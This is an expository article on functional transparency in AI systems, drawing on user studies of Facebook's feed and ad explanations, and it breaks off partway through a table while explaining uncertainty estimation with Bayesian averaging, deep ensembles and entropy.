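# Functional transparency in AI: explaining the algorithm, exposing uncertainty and designing disclosures

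## What functional transparency means

Functional transparency is knowledge of how a computer system as a whole turns its inputs into outputs. A borrower has it if she knows which facts a bank's software weighs and by what rule. If she knows only that the computer refused her, the system is opaque to her, or a "black box". Functional transparency matters most where software makes or shapes decisions about people, as in lending, medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing. It has become harder to achieve as programs that derive their rules from data have replaced programs whose rules were written by people.

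### A refused loan

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn through an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). A bank's automated system decides on loans using only the applicant's age, yearly income and current account balance. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 applies, and the system refuses her.

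Each of the three facts is a feature, a piece of recorded information that the system takes as input. The output is a prediction, here an estimate of how likely she is to repay. Her record is a list of numbers, x₀ = (32, 50,000, 4,000), and a decision function f turns any such list x into a score, f(x). The bank sets a threshold t and lends to applicants with f(x) ≥ t. Her score, f(x₀), fell below t.

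No one at the bank needs to have written f, because in machine learning a computer finds the function through training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the most common form of training. Researchers give a learning algorithm past cases, each paired with its known outcome (for a lender, old loans and whether the borrowers repaid). The algorithm then searches a large family of candidate functions for the one whose predictions deviate least, on average, from those outcomes. Researchers test this function on a separate set of cases. Practitioners usually call the resulting function "the model".

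A global explanation describes how the model treats every possible applicant, while a local explanation accounts for a single prediction. In the example, the bank also advises the woman to raise her balance to $14,000 and reapply. This is a counterfactual explanation, a type of local explanation that gives a set of inputs, close to the actual ones, that would have reversed the decision. The advice is correct if the bank lends to anyone with a balance of at least $14,000. It is also correct if the bank lends to anyone with either that balance or an income of at least $60,000, but in that case she can't learn from it that a pay rise would have worked just as well. She would need a global explanation to know which rule the bank uses.

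### Creel's three forms

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguished three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is "knowledge of the algorithmic functioning of the whole", which allows someone to know the high-level rules by which the system transforms an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Functional and structural transparency differ because an algorithm is abstract, so programmers can write the same one in different languages and arrange the parts of the code differently.

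A supermarket till with a three-for-two offer illustrates all three kinds of transparency. A shopper who knows that the cheapest of any three items is free has functional transparency about the offer. A programmer who knows how the code groups the items in a basket, sorts them by price and subtracts the lowest has structural transparency. Knowing the rule may not tell the shopper why the till charged her full price at ten past four on Tuesday. A manager who finds out that the till had not yet loaded that week's offers has run transparency.

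Creel holds that a person can have any one of these forms without the others, and her cases from science support this. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which correlation function they wanted to compute, and they implemented it in two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that their field hadn't known about. They had understood the algorithm without fully knowing how it was realised in code. With balloon-borne telescopes, errors can arise during the run, when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Such errors would be hard to detect from the algorithm or the code.

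Creel's most everyday example is the risk score that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Such scores often count prior arrests. If the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the data are biased, and Creel points out that examining the algorithm or the code will not reveal this. Similarly, if the bank's record of the loan applicant's balance is a year out of date, even a perfect statement of its lending rule would not show her the error. Functional transparency is valuable, but by definition it does not extend to problems in the data.

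Neural networks show how someone can have a system's code without understanding how it functions. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass weighted sums to one another. Anyone who has the weights can, at least for a smaller network, trace an input through all the units and arrive at the network's output. In all but the smallest networks, though, the output is difficult to predict without doing the whole trace, and the trace does not explain why the classification succeeded or how much each unit contributed. Creel concludes that these networks lack functional transparency.

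The problem can also arise without machine learning. Climate models grow as scientists add sub-models for clouds, sea ice or vegetation, and programmers make the pieces fit with local fixes that have no theoretical motivation. The accumulated fixes have changed the algorithm, though the model may still look as if it follows a tidy one.

One point in Creel's account needs settling before the account can be of much use to people outside science. A machine-learning system contains two algorithms, the training procedure and the decision function it produces, and Creel's functional transparency covers both. Stein and Raidl separate them. They call it prediction opacity when people do not know what real-world patterns the function encodes, and learning opacity when people do not understand how training produced the function. Even designers with full access to the training process may face learning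 opacity. A refused applicant lacks knowledge of the decision function. She has little use for the training procedure, which may be a textbook method that anyone can look up.

Creel argues that following one path through a program is not enough for functional transparency. Otherwise, a hopelessly complex program might pass as transparent because one faulty input leads straight to an error message. She adds that transparency of individual predictions cannot substitute for transparency of the model. Yet she also credits LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one case, with providing "a type of functional transparency", because it supplies the parts of the algorithm relevant to that decision. These positions are in tension, though not quite contradictory. The stricter reading, which excludes local explanations, seems preferable because her definition concerns the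 whole algorithm. As the two lending rules above illustrate, a local explanation can be accurate without establishing which rule the model follows.

### Transparent to whom

Creel studied the opacity that skilled builders and users of a system face. She deliberately left out opacity that arises because a company or government conceals information, or because people cannot understand the information they receive. Those two problems probably cause most of the difficulty for a bank's customer.

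Other writers define transparency in relation to its audience. According to Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, whether a process is opaque to someone depends on what that person knows and wants to find out, and on how much information a human being can handle. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, gives the example of log-probabilities, the raw numbers that express the likelihood a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A machine-learning engineer can read them in a terminal, but they are useless to a compliance officer who has to certify whether the model invents medical claims.

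When transparency depends on the audience, it involves two parties. The provider is the organisation that builds or runs the system and owes others information about it. The recipient is the person the information is meant for, such as an applicant, a doctor or a regulator.

The term "functional transparency" has no settled meaning. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven definitions of transparency alone, ranging from disclosing how data was collected to disclosing whatever others need to reproduce a system's performance. By a lack of functional transparency, they mean that a system gives no insight into the connection between input and output, which is close to Creel's sense. The philosopher Joel Walmsley applies the term to a system's inner workings and contrasts it with "outward" transparency about the relations between a system,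 its developers, its users and the media. He considers functional transparency much harder to attain in many cases.

A narrower, mathematical use appears in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026). There a model is functionally transparent if its prediction function is a sum of terms that each involve one feature or a pair of features. For the loan, that would mean

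f(age, income, balance) = f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(balance) + f₁₂(age, income) + f₁₃(age, balance) + f₂₃(income, balance).

The bank could draw each of the first three terms as a curve and each of the others as a shaded map, and a patient reader could work out any applicant's score from the six pictures. This property of the model is a kind of interpretability, which *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of transparency in language models, defines as the extent to which humans can directly understand a model's structure and parameters. Creel's functional transparency, however, is something a person has. If a bank used a model of exactly this form but didn't show an applicant the pictures, the applicant would know no more than before.

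### Three questions

People who are subject to such a system or have to work with it can reasonably ask how it works, how likely it is to be wrong, and what information the provider owes them in a form they can use. Each question has its own line of research, with a paper that set out the approach. In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) ran an online experiment on different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed to find out what people gain from an account of how a system works. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argued that understanding a model's behaviour may not be enough for people to judge whether it is wrong or lacks the knowledge for its task, and that providers should also communicate how uncertain its predictions are. In *Disclosure by Design*, Norval, Cornelius and colleagues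 (2022) proposed that organisations treat the information they disclose as a user interface and design it around its recipients' needs.

In *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability*, Hosain, Anik and colleagues (2023) draw on all three papers under the name of functional transparency. Their paper is useful because it groups these approaches together. It reports no results from users showing that the combination works, so the evidence has to come from research on the separate approaches.

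The grouping is also looser than Creel's definition. Explaining the algorithm is a direct attempt at functional transparency in her sense. An uncertainty estimate doesn't explain the algorithm, but it helps people judge how far to rely on the output. Bhatt and colleagues class it as algorithmic transparency, which is information about a model's behaviour. They distinguish this from procedural transparency, which is information about how developers made the model, such as its code or dataset details. A disclosure can contain almost anything. Norval and colleagues, for example, worked with the personal data that organisations hold on individuals, which in Creel's scheme is closer to run transparency because it concerns the inputs.

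There is still a practical case for treating the approaches together. A person may know the bank's rule but not know that the bank had very little data on people like her. Even if she is entitled to both pieces of information, she may receive them as database files that she cannot read.

For the applicant with $4,000 in her account, an explanation of the algorithm would show how the bank combines age, income and balance into a score for every applicant, and where the threshold lies. An uncertainty estimate would show how likely the prediction about her is to be wrong, for example because few past borrowers resembled her. A well-designed disclosure would give her, in language she can follow, the record the bank used, the resulting decision, and how to correct the record or contest the decision.

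## Telling people how an algorithm works

Many of the experiments on explaining algorithms to users concern social media, especially Facebook's News Feed, the list of posts users see when they open the site. Facebook's software selects and orders these posts from everything that a user's friends and followed pages have posted. An explanation might alert people to this selection, let them predict it, or help them judge whether it is good. The experiments suggest that alerting people is easy but helping them judge the results is hard.

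### Users who did not know

For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in gender, age, race and income. All but one used the site every day. The researchers asked each participant whether a story would appear in their feed if a friend called Sarah made it visible to all her friends. Twenty-five people (62.5%) thought that it would. They attributed any friends' stories they missed to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

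The researchers then showed participants what the filter had been doing. Their application, FeedVis, displayed every story by the participant's friends in one column and only the stories that Facebook had let through in another. A separate screen sorted friends by how often their stories appeared. People who hadn't known about the filter were surprised and angry at first, and participants were most upset when close friends and relatives were missing. Many had assumed that a friend had chosen to exclude them. By the end of the session, most were satisfied with their feeds. In a follow-up two to six months later, most reported being about as satisfied as before the study, but they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it.

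FeedVis let participants compare what Facebook had shown them with what it had left out, without explaining the rule behind the selection. The comparison was enough to correct a mistaken belief about their friends. The sample was small and local, and public awareness of feed algorithms has surely grown since 2015.

People who know that an algorithm exists but not what it does tend to make up their own explanations of it. Researchers call these informal and often incomplete beliefs folk theories. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* identified ten of them through interviews with 40 Facebook users. Users act on these theories. Eslami and colleagues recount that some teenagers added product names to their posts because they believed the feed favoured commercial keywords. Other users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when in fact the feed kept showing those pictures because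 they were popular.

### Four explanations of the News Feed

Rader and colleagues compared four kinds of written explanation in their online experiment. A What explanation discloses that an algorithm selects the posts. A How explanation describes how it selects them. A Why explanation gives the company's reasons for using it, such as helping people find the posts that matter to them. An Objective explanation describes the system's development, with the company continually improving the feed and aiming for it to be impartial.

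The researchers looked for four effects. Awareness was knowing that the system exists and does something. Correctness was participants' ability to judge whether the feed's output was right, and interpretability was their ability to judge whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent. Accountability covered whether they could tell if the system was biased and if they could control what they saw.

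All four kinds of explanation raised awareness and helped participants judge bias and control. They were less effective for correctness and interpretability. Only a How explanation describes the mechanism, so participants could evidently become "more aware of how the system works" without learning the rule. Awareness in this sense falls well short of functional transparency as Creel defined it.

The weaker result for correctness is easier to understand given the kind of explanation participants saw. *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018), which proposes more interpretable feeds as a remedy for misinformation, points out that Rader and colleagues used a general explanation of the News Feed. Because such a text is the same for everyone, a user cannot learn from it why her cousin's wedding photos never appeared. To judge whether her feed is correct, she would need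 to know what the system left out, as Eslami's participants did, and have some standard for what a correct feed contains, but a description of the mechanism provides neither.

Users may not ask for the mechanism. In the interviews for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), Facebook users wanted explanations that were short, free of technical detail and clear about the aim of the recommended content. That is closest to a Why explanation, but there is some reason to be wary of giving people only what they ask for. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020), a working paper on customer satisfaction, draws on a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments. Participants considered explanations of an algorithm's purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by an unfair mechanism. A lender could therefore truthfully tell applicants that its software exists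 to prevent unaffordable debt, and they might feel fairly treated by a rule they would reject if they saw it.

### A known rule can still be a bad one

Even a complete and accurate How explanation only partly helps people judge whether an algorithm is correct. Suppose the bank from the loan example publishes its whole decision function, which subtracts points from applicants aged 30 to 34. The 32-year-old applicant can now check the bank's arithmetic and predict how it would treat her next year. She still can't tell whether borrowers of that age default more often in general or just happened to in the old loans from which the computer derived the function. Even if they do default more often, she may reasonably doubt that the bank should hold that against her.

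Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, write that people usually consider a rule justified if it matches their intuitions. They might accept a rule that lowers the score for low income, for example, because it seems reasonable. But organisations often value machine learning because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition, and intuition can't show whether those relationships justify a rule. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people need explanations of how the model was developed to know why its rules are what they are. For the applicant, that would mean learning which past loans the bank used, what it counted as a default, and how it tested the model.

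Knowing the rule still helps people find faults. If the bank's function counted the same debt twice, an applicant who read it could spot the error without knowing how the bank built it. Functional transparency is better at exposing certain bad decisions than at confirming good ones, which fits the uneven results Rader and colleagues obtained.

### What people learn from an explanation

Participants can misjudge how well they understand an algorithm, so some researchers test them. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to study a graduate admissions algorithm and then answer twelve questions about it. About 70% reported little or no knowledge of algorithms.

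The algorithm was a simple one. Each fictional applicant had fifteen attributes, such as test scores and grades, and the model combined them in a weighted sum,

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅,

where each x is an attribute and each w is the weight that training gave it. Cut-off points on s divided applicants into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept.

The researchers built four interfaces. Two were white-box, with a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and two were black-box, showing only the attributes and the decision. One of each type was interactive, so users could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed. The other two were static, so users could only browse fixed examples. A control group saw a plain list of the attributes.

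The researchers asked participants how the algorithm would classify an applicant, which change would help an applicant most, and what effect certain attributes had. For the last type of question, they hid the attributes' names so that participants couldn't rely on common assumptions, such as that higher grades help.

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
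| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Interactivity added about two correct answers, and the white-box chart added about one. The gain from the static black-box version was too small to distinguish from chance. Education and technical literacy made no detectable difference to how much an interface helped. The white-box chart improved people's scores but didn't make them feel they understood the algorithm better, perhaps because it showed them how complex the algorithm was.

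The best group still missed more than a third of the questions. These participants could see the complete formula and experiment with it freely, and they spent about twelve minutes on it. Real decision functions are often far more complicated, and few refused applicants will get an interactive tool.

Trust did not change. In their comments, participants objected to things that explaining the formula could not have altered. One was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others thought an algorithm would overlook exceptional cases, or wanted the chance to make their case to an admissions officer. Some distrusted the attributes with hidden names, but these appeared in every condition, so they can't explain why trust did not differ between conditions.

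Participants had little apparent reason to trust the formula more once they understood it. Two of the paper's authors had labelled the fictional applicants themselves to create the training data, and participants received no evidence that the resulting decisions were good. The fact that understanding the formula did not increase trust should therefore not be counted as a failure of the explanations.

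### Explanations and expectations

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built the E-meter, which estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It uses a linear regression, a weighted sum like the admissions formula, over the 600 words that best predicted mood in earlier users' diary entries. Its estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

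Users wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience. In one version of the E-meter, they saw only a gauge that moved as they typed. The other version also coloured each word by the mood the algorithm associated with it, which showed users nearly everything the algorithm did.

Twelve students tried the system first. Some who saw only the gauge were baffled, and one suspected that its movement was fake. Seeing the coloured words reassured several of them. One student, whose story about a friend's arrest was rated too positive, worked out that the words "my best friend" had raised the score. The colours made another student doubt their theory of how the gauge worked: "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart."

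In a second study with 41 people, the researchers measured what they call expectation violation, the gap v between how positive a user thought her text was and how positive the E-meter rated it. Among users who saw only the gauge, perceived accuracy fell steeply as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.90). Among users who saw the coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fitted model was roughly

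perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74v − 1.41w + 1.06vw,

where w is 1 for users who saw the coloured words and 0 for the others. Setting w to 1 changes the prediction by −1.41 + 1.06v, which is negative when v is below about 1.3 and positive above that. The colours therefore lowered confidence in people whose expectations the E-meter had met, and raised it in people whose expectations it had violated.

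Springer and Whittaker explain this through the norms of conversation. People want an explanation when something surprises them and find one odd when nothing has surprised them, so an explanation from a system that seems to be working well can make them doubt it. Springer and Whittaker suggest that designers think harder about which situations call for an explanation.

The doubters had arguably learned something true. A participant who wrote "I was not thrilled" saw the E-meter treat "thrilled" as a very positive word, and others noticed that it ignored context. These are real defects of the algorithm, and a user who had received one plausible rating had no other way to discover them. The reassured users are more worrying, because an explanation of how the E-meter worked made them think better of it just after it had misjudged their writing. If an explanation is meant to give people well-founded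 confidence, a rise or fall in their confidence is a poor measure of its success. The size of these effects is uncertain, though, because the study had only 41 participants and the task had no consequences for them.

### Which algorithms people can predict

People had trouble with the E-meter and the admissions formula, even though both are simple by the standards of machine learning. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* that ordinary users may still be able to understand a large neural network. In their account, understanding depends on how complicated the algorithm's behaviour is for a person to think about, which can differ greatly from how complicated it is to compute. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may have millions of parameters, yet anyone who knows what cats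 and dogs are can predict its answers.

Their theory concerns mental models, the working ideas of a system's behaviour that people use to predict it. To form one, a person has to recognise what the system responds to, put this together into a single idea, and apply the idea to new cases. Each step places a requirement on the algorithm:

- It must be available, meaning that its underlying concept comes readily to mind. Users looking at a feed soon think of likes, but hardly anyone thinks of commas.
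- It must be compact, so that a person can hold it as one concept. Likes, replies and shares can merge into the familiar idea of engagement. A mixture of engagement, toxicity and factual tone can't.
- It must be aligned, in the sense that the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. (This has nothing to do with AI alignment in the sense of giving AI systems human values.) "Newest first" leaves no room for disagreement, while people differ over what is funny.

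Popowski and colleagues claim that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three requirements. They tested this on 1,250 Americans, about 50 for each of 25 ways to rank a feed of political posts. Participants first saw a feed with the top-ranked posts above and very low-ranked ones below, but no description of the ranking. They then practised guessing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, learning whether they were right, and finally made such guesses without feedback. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

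| Requirements met | Rankings tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Most likes; newest first; severe toxicity; factual presentation; writing quality | 79.6% or higher for each |
| Available and compact | Caring; achievement; likes with random noise; factual presentation with noise | Just over 60% for noisy likes, lower for the rest |
| Available and aligned | A ratio of likes, views and retweets; two rankings that reverse direction for some posts; a mix of engagement, factual presentation and toxicity | 60% or lower |
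| Compact and aligned | First-person pronouns; odd digits; commas; mentions of time | Just over 60% for mentions of time, lower for the rest |
| Available only | A mix of conservative values; the engagement ratio with noise | 60% or lower |
| Compact only | First-person pronouns with noise; a vague notion of winter | 60% or lower |
| Aligned only | A mix of grammatical features; a grammatical ranking that switches rules | 60% or lower |
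| None | The grammatical mix with noise; caring combined with punctuation | 60% or lower |

Average accuracy was 85% for the rankings that met all three requirements and 54% for the others. Meeting only one or two requirements brought no detectable benefit. Computational complexity made little difference. People predicted the scores for toxicity, factual presentation and writing quality far better than a simple count of pronouns, even though large language models or other neural networks produced those scores.

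The results also show that participants had more trouble figuring out how the ranking worked than applying a correct idea of it. Those who described the ranking exactly right predicted it with 97.5% accuracy, but only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that closely or fully matched it. Of those 133, 125 had a ranking that met all three requirements. When engagement played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants believed that it did. Some participants added factors after each wrong guess until their theory was too vague for any further example to refute.

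Participants could predict the algorithm's decisions accurately without understanding how it worked. One participant thought that it favoured short posts and reached 87% accuracy, though it actually used the ratio of likes, retweets and views. Length correlated with that ratio in this set of posts. A loan applicant could make the same mistake about a bank that looks at balances, if people with high incomes usually have high balances. She might believe that the bank looks at income, predict most of its decisions correctly, and then spend a year seeking a better-paid job when she should have been saving.

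Part of the "if and only if" claim is true almost by definition, because someone who recognises a concept, grasps it as a whole and applies it exactly as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. The informative finding is that accuracy dropped sharply when a ranking failed any one requirement. That finding comes from a single domain and a session of about twenty minutes. The researchers chose rankings that clearly met or clearly failed each requirement, and some of them, such as odd digits, are contrived. They did not test personalised feeds, and their posts all concerned politics, which probably made differences in toxicity or tone easier to see. The requirements also come in degrees, as the middling result for noisy likes illustrates.

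Participants in this experiment had to infer each rule from examples and never received an explanation, which is the most important fact about the experiment for designing explanations. The three requirements therefore suggest where telling people the rule would help and where it wouldn't, but this remains to be tested.

If an algorithm fails only on availability, one sentence may be enough to explain it. A user who reads that the feed puts posts with the most commas first can apply that rule at once. Participants who found the right idea were highly accurate, which suggests that she would apply it well.

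It is harder to fix an explanation that isn't compact. A provider can list all the signals and weights in a tangled formula, but readers can't combine them in their heads. Cheng's participants, who faced fifteen weighted attributes, probably had this problem. Popowski and colleagues suggest that a platform could show users a combined engagement score, or state much more precisely how it weighs different signals. They add that companies may not want to, because this would make the system easier to game. The remaining option is to change the algorithm so that its behaviour matches an idea people can keep in mind.

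Naming a concept can mislead users when the system applies it differently than they would. A user who learns that a feed rewards "quality" will apply her own notion of quality. She needs examples, especially borderline cases where the system's rating differs from hers.

A predictive mental model also falls short of functional transparency in Creel's sense. Participants could predict the toxicity ranking without knowing how the network arrived at its scores. Being able to predict the ranking may be enough for someone who browses for entertainment, but Popowski and colleagues describe a user who writes about past self-harm to find others in recovery and needs to know exactly what content the system treats as inappropriate. Detecting errors often requires knowledge of the internals as well.

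### True statements that mislead

An audit of Facebook's advertising shows that a company can say nothing false and still give people the wrong idea. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri et al., 2018) examines the text users saw when they clicked "Why am I seeing this?" beside an advertisement. The text typically gave one reason, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in Facebook. It then added that there "may be other reasons", including that the advertiser wanted to reach people of a certain age in a certain place.

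To check such statements, the researchers had to know which criteria the advertiser had chosen, so they bought 135 advertising campaigns themselves, aimed at audiences that included 35 volunteers. They also wrote a browser extension that collected advertisements and explanations from the volunteers. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers compared the resulting explanations with the criteria they had set. The small number of volunteers matters less here because a single counterexample is enough to prove that explanations are not always complete.

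The paper calls an explanation incomplete if it omits criteria the advertiser used, and incorrect if it asserts a criterion the advertiser didn't use. An explanation is misleading if everything it asserts is correct but it also lists, as a possibility, a criterion the advertiser never chose.

Facebook's explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They gave at most one of the attributes the researchers had targeted, however many there were. Facebook chose which one by a fixed pattern, based on the type of attribute and how many users had it, and favoured the most common, although a rarer one would usually be more useful to the user. If an advertisement targets one attribute that 90% of users have and another that 1% have, a user who is shown only the common one learns almost nothing about why she in particular saw the advertisement.

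An advertiser could also use this pattern to hide how it targets people. Suppose a company wants to reach people interested in a particular illness, and adds the requirement that they also be interested in Facebook. The extra requirement barely changes the audience, but the explanation would now mention only the interest in Facebook. The user would read a true explanation without learning that the company had targeted her because of her interest in the illness.

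The words "may be other reasons" similarly keep the explanation from being strictly false. It sometimes suggested criteria that the researchers had never specified, but Facebook claimed only that these might have played a part. Readers could not tell the real criteria from the others.

Andreou and colleagues divide the path to an advertisement into three processes: Facebook infers attributes about its users, advertisers choose an audience by those attributes, and an auction decides which eligible advertisement each user sees. The button explained only the advertiser's choice. A separate page listed attributes that Facebook had inferred about the user, but it was often vague about which action had led to an inference. It also left out information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. At the time, brokers supplied about 45% of the ready-made attributes available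 to US advertisers.

### What platforms offer

In 2019, Facebook introduced a similar button for ordinary posts, which gave examples of the user's own interactions that had contributed to the ranking (*Why Am I Seeing This?*, 2019). It also expanded its ad explanations to give more detail when an advertiser had uploaded a customer list that matched the user's profile. Search Engine Land, a marketing publication, reported that Facebook's parent company, Meta, later added information about machine learning to the ad tool.

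These buttons explain single items. To explain whole systems, Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) introduced 22 "system cards", 14 of them about Facebook, written for people without technical knowledge. Each card describes how one part of the service, such as the main feed or the short videos, ranks content and which controls the user has. The cards are How explanations, and they give some of the predictions each system makes. Meta also states that it combines a wide variety of predictions. By the standard of Popowski and colleagues, such a system is unlikely to be compact, and a user could read the card carefully and still fail to predict her feed.

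*Behind the Feed* (2026) examines the cues that six major platforms build into their interfaces to show how they choose content. It classifies the cues by their design, the information they contain and what users can do in response. The cues differ widely between platforms and are often hard to find, which makes it difficult to compare platforms or to establish whether the cues lead to any real accountability.

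Platforms have also begun to give users more control. Instagram's Your Algorithm feature lets users influence what it recommends, though EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* cautions that the company's ranking systems might still make most of the decisions. Such controls could also serve as explanations, because a user who turns a topic down can see how her feed changes. Cheng's participants learned most when they could change the inputs and watch the result.

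However, her satisfaction would be weak evidence that she had learned anything. In earlier research that Springer and Whittaker describe, people were happier with their news feeds after receiving controls that did nothing. Hsu et al. (2025) set out to test why a fake slider might have this effect. For instance, users may expect a better feed, or they may value being able to take control even if they never do. To find out whether users learn anything from its controls, a platform would have to ask them to predict what a control will do, and then check whether they were right.

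## Estimating how uncertain a prediction is

An explanation can account for an output just as well when the output is wrong or when the model had almost no data to learn from. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want providers to report how uncertain a prediction is as well as the reasons for the prediction.

Suppose nearly all of the bank's past borrowers were over 30, and a 19-year-old applies for a loan. If the bank scores applicants with a weighted sum, the formula will still produce a score for her. The bank can accurately show her how her age, income and balance add up to that score, but she won't learn from this that the bank has hardly any experience of lending to people her age.

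Bhatt and colleagues use the example of a model that diagnoses breast cancer. The disease is more common in older patients, so the training data may include few younger ones, and the model may make more mistakes about them. With an uncertainty estimate, a doctor could know to rely less on the output for a younger patient. The hospital could also have the system pass its most uncertain cases to a doctor. A method called CLUE explains uncertainty estimates by identifying which features of a case make the model uncertain.

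### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data. For example, two borrowers may have the same age, income and balance, yet one repays and the other defaults. Even if the bank knew the exact default rate among such borrowers, it could not tell which of them would default, and more records of the same kind would not help.

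Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which function is right. The bank may have too few past borrowers of a certain kind to choose between several functions that fit its data equally well, and more data can reduce this problem. It may also have chosen the wrong type of model, such as a weighted sum for a relationship that isn't linear, in which case choosing a better model can reduce the uncertainty.

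The boundary between the two kinds depends on what the analyst measures. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that adding features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If the bank learns that one of the two borrowers has a permanent job and the other's contract ends next month, their records are no longer identical. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as random. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance.

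Most classifiers already output probabilities, which express aleatoric uncertainty. But a single trained function can't show what other plausible functions would have predicted, so the most common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty use many functions.

### Averaging over models

The Bayesian approach begins with a set of candidate functions, each identified by its weights w, and a prior probability p(w) for each. After seeing the data D, the bank updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

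p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

Functions that made the observed data likely gain probability, and the others lose it. To predict whether an applicant with features x will default, the bank averages the predictions of all the functions, weighted by their updated probabilities:

p(default | x, D) = Σ p(default | x, w) p(w | D).

For example, suppose the bank considers only two functions for a certain kind of applicant. Function A gives a 10% chance of default and function B gives 90%, and the bank initially finds them equally plausible, so its averaged prediction is 50%. The bank then lends to one such applicant, who repays. Repayment had a 90% chance under A and a 10% chance under B, so the probability that A is correct rises to 90% and the averaged prediction falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If another such borrower repays, the prediction falls to about 11%.

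The exact calculation is infeasible for a neural network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), reports that common approximations explore only functions close to a single solution. These approximations miss very different functions that fit the data just as well, so they underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

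Deep ensembles are a simpler alternative, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Create several networks, five by default, and give each its own random starting weights.
2. Train each network separately on all the training data, in random order. The training should use a proper scoring rule, a measure on which a network gets its best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.
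3. Run a new case through every network.
4. Average the predicted probabilities to get the ensemble's prediction, and use the differences between them to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Many older ensemble methods train each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct cases on average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Random starting weights and random ordering of the data already produced enough variety among the networks.

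Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate functions is true and gradually concentrates its weight on that function as data accumulate. An ensemble weights all its members equally however much data there is, which can work better when none of them is right.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, although their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, and adding more helps little. Ensembles are also less suited to the common practice of adapting a large existing model to a new task. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains that networks adapted from the same model tend to be too similar for averaging to help much.

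### The same probability for different reasons

Suppose the bank trains four models and uses them to assess two applicants, Ana and Ben. For Ana, all four give a 0.5 chance of default. For Ben, two give 0.1 and two give 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for both applicants, so a bank that reports only the average would describe them identically.

Entropy can tell them apart. It measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and for a chance of default p it is

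H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. Expected entropy is the average entropy of their individual predictions, and it is used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is total uncertainty minus expected entropy. It measures how much the models disagree and is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

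| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of default from the four models | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |
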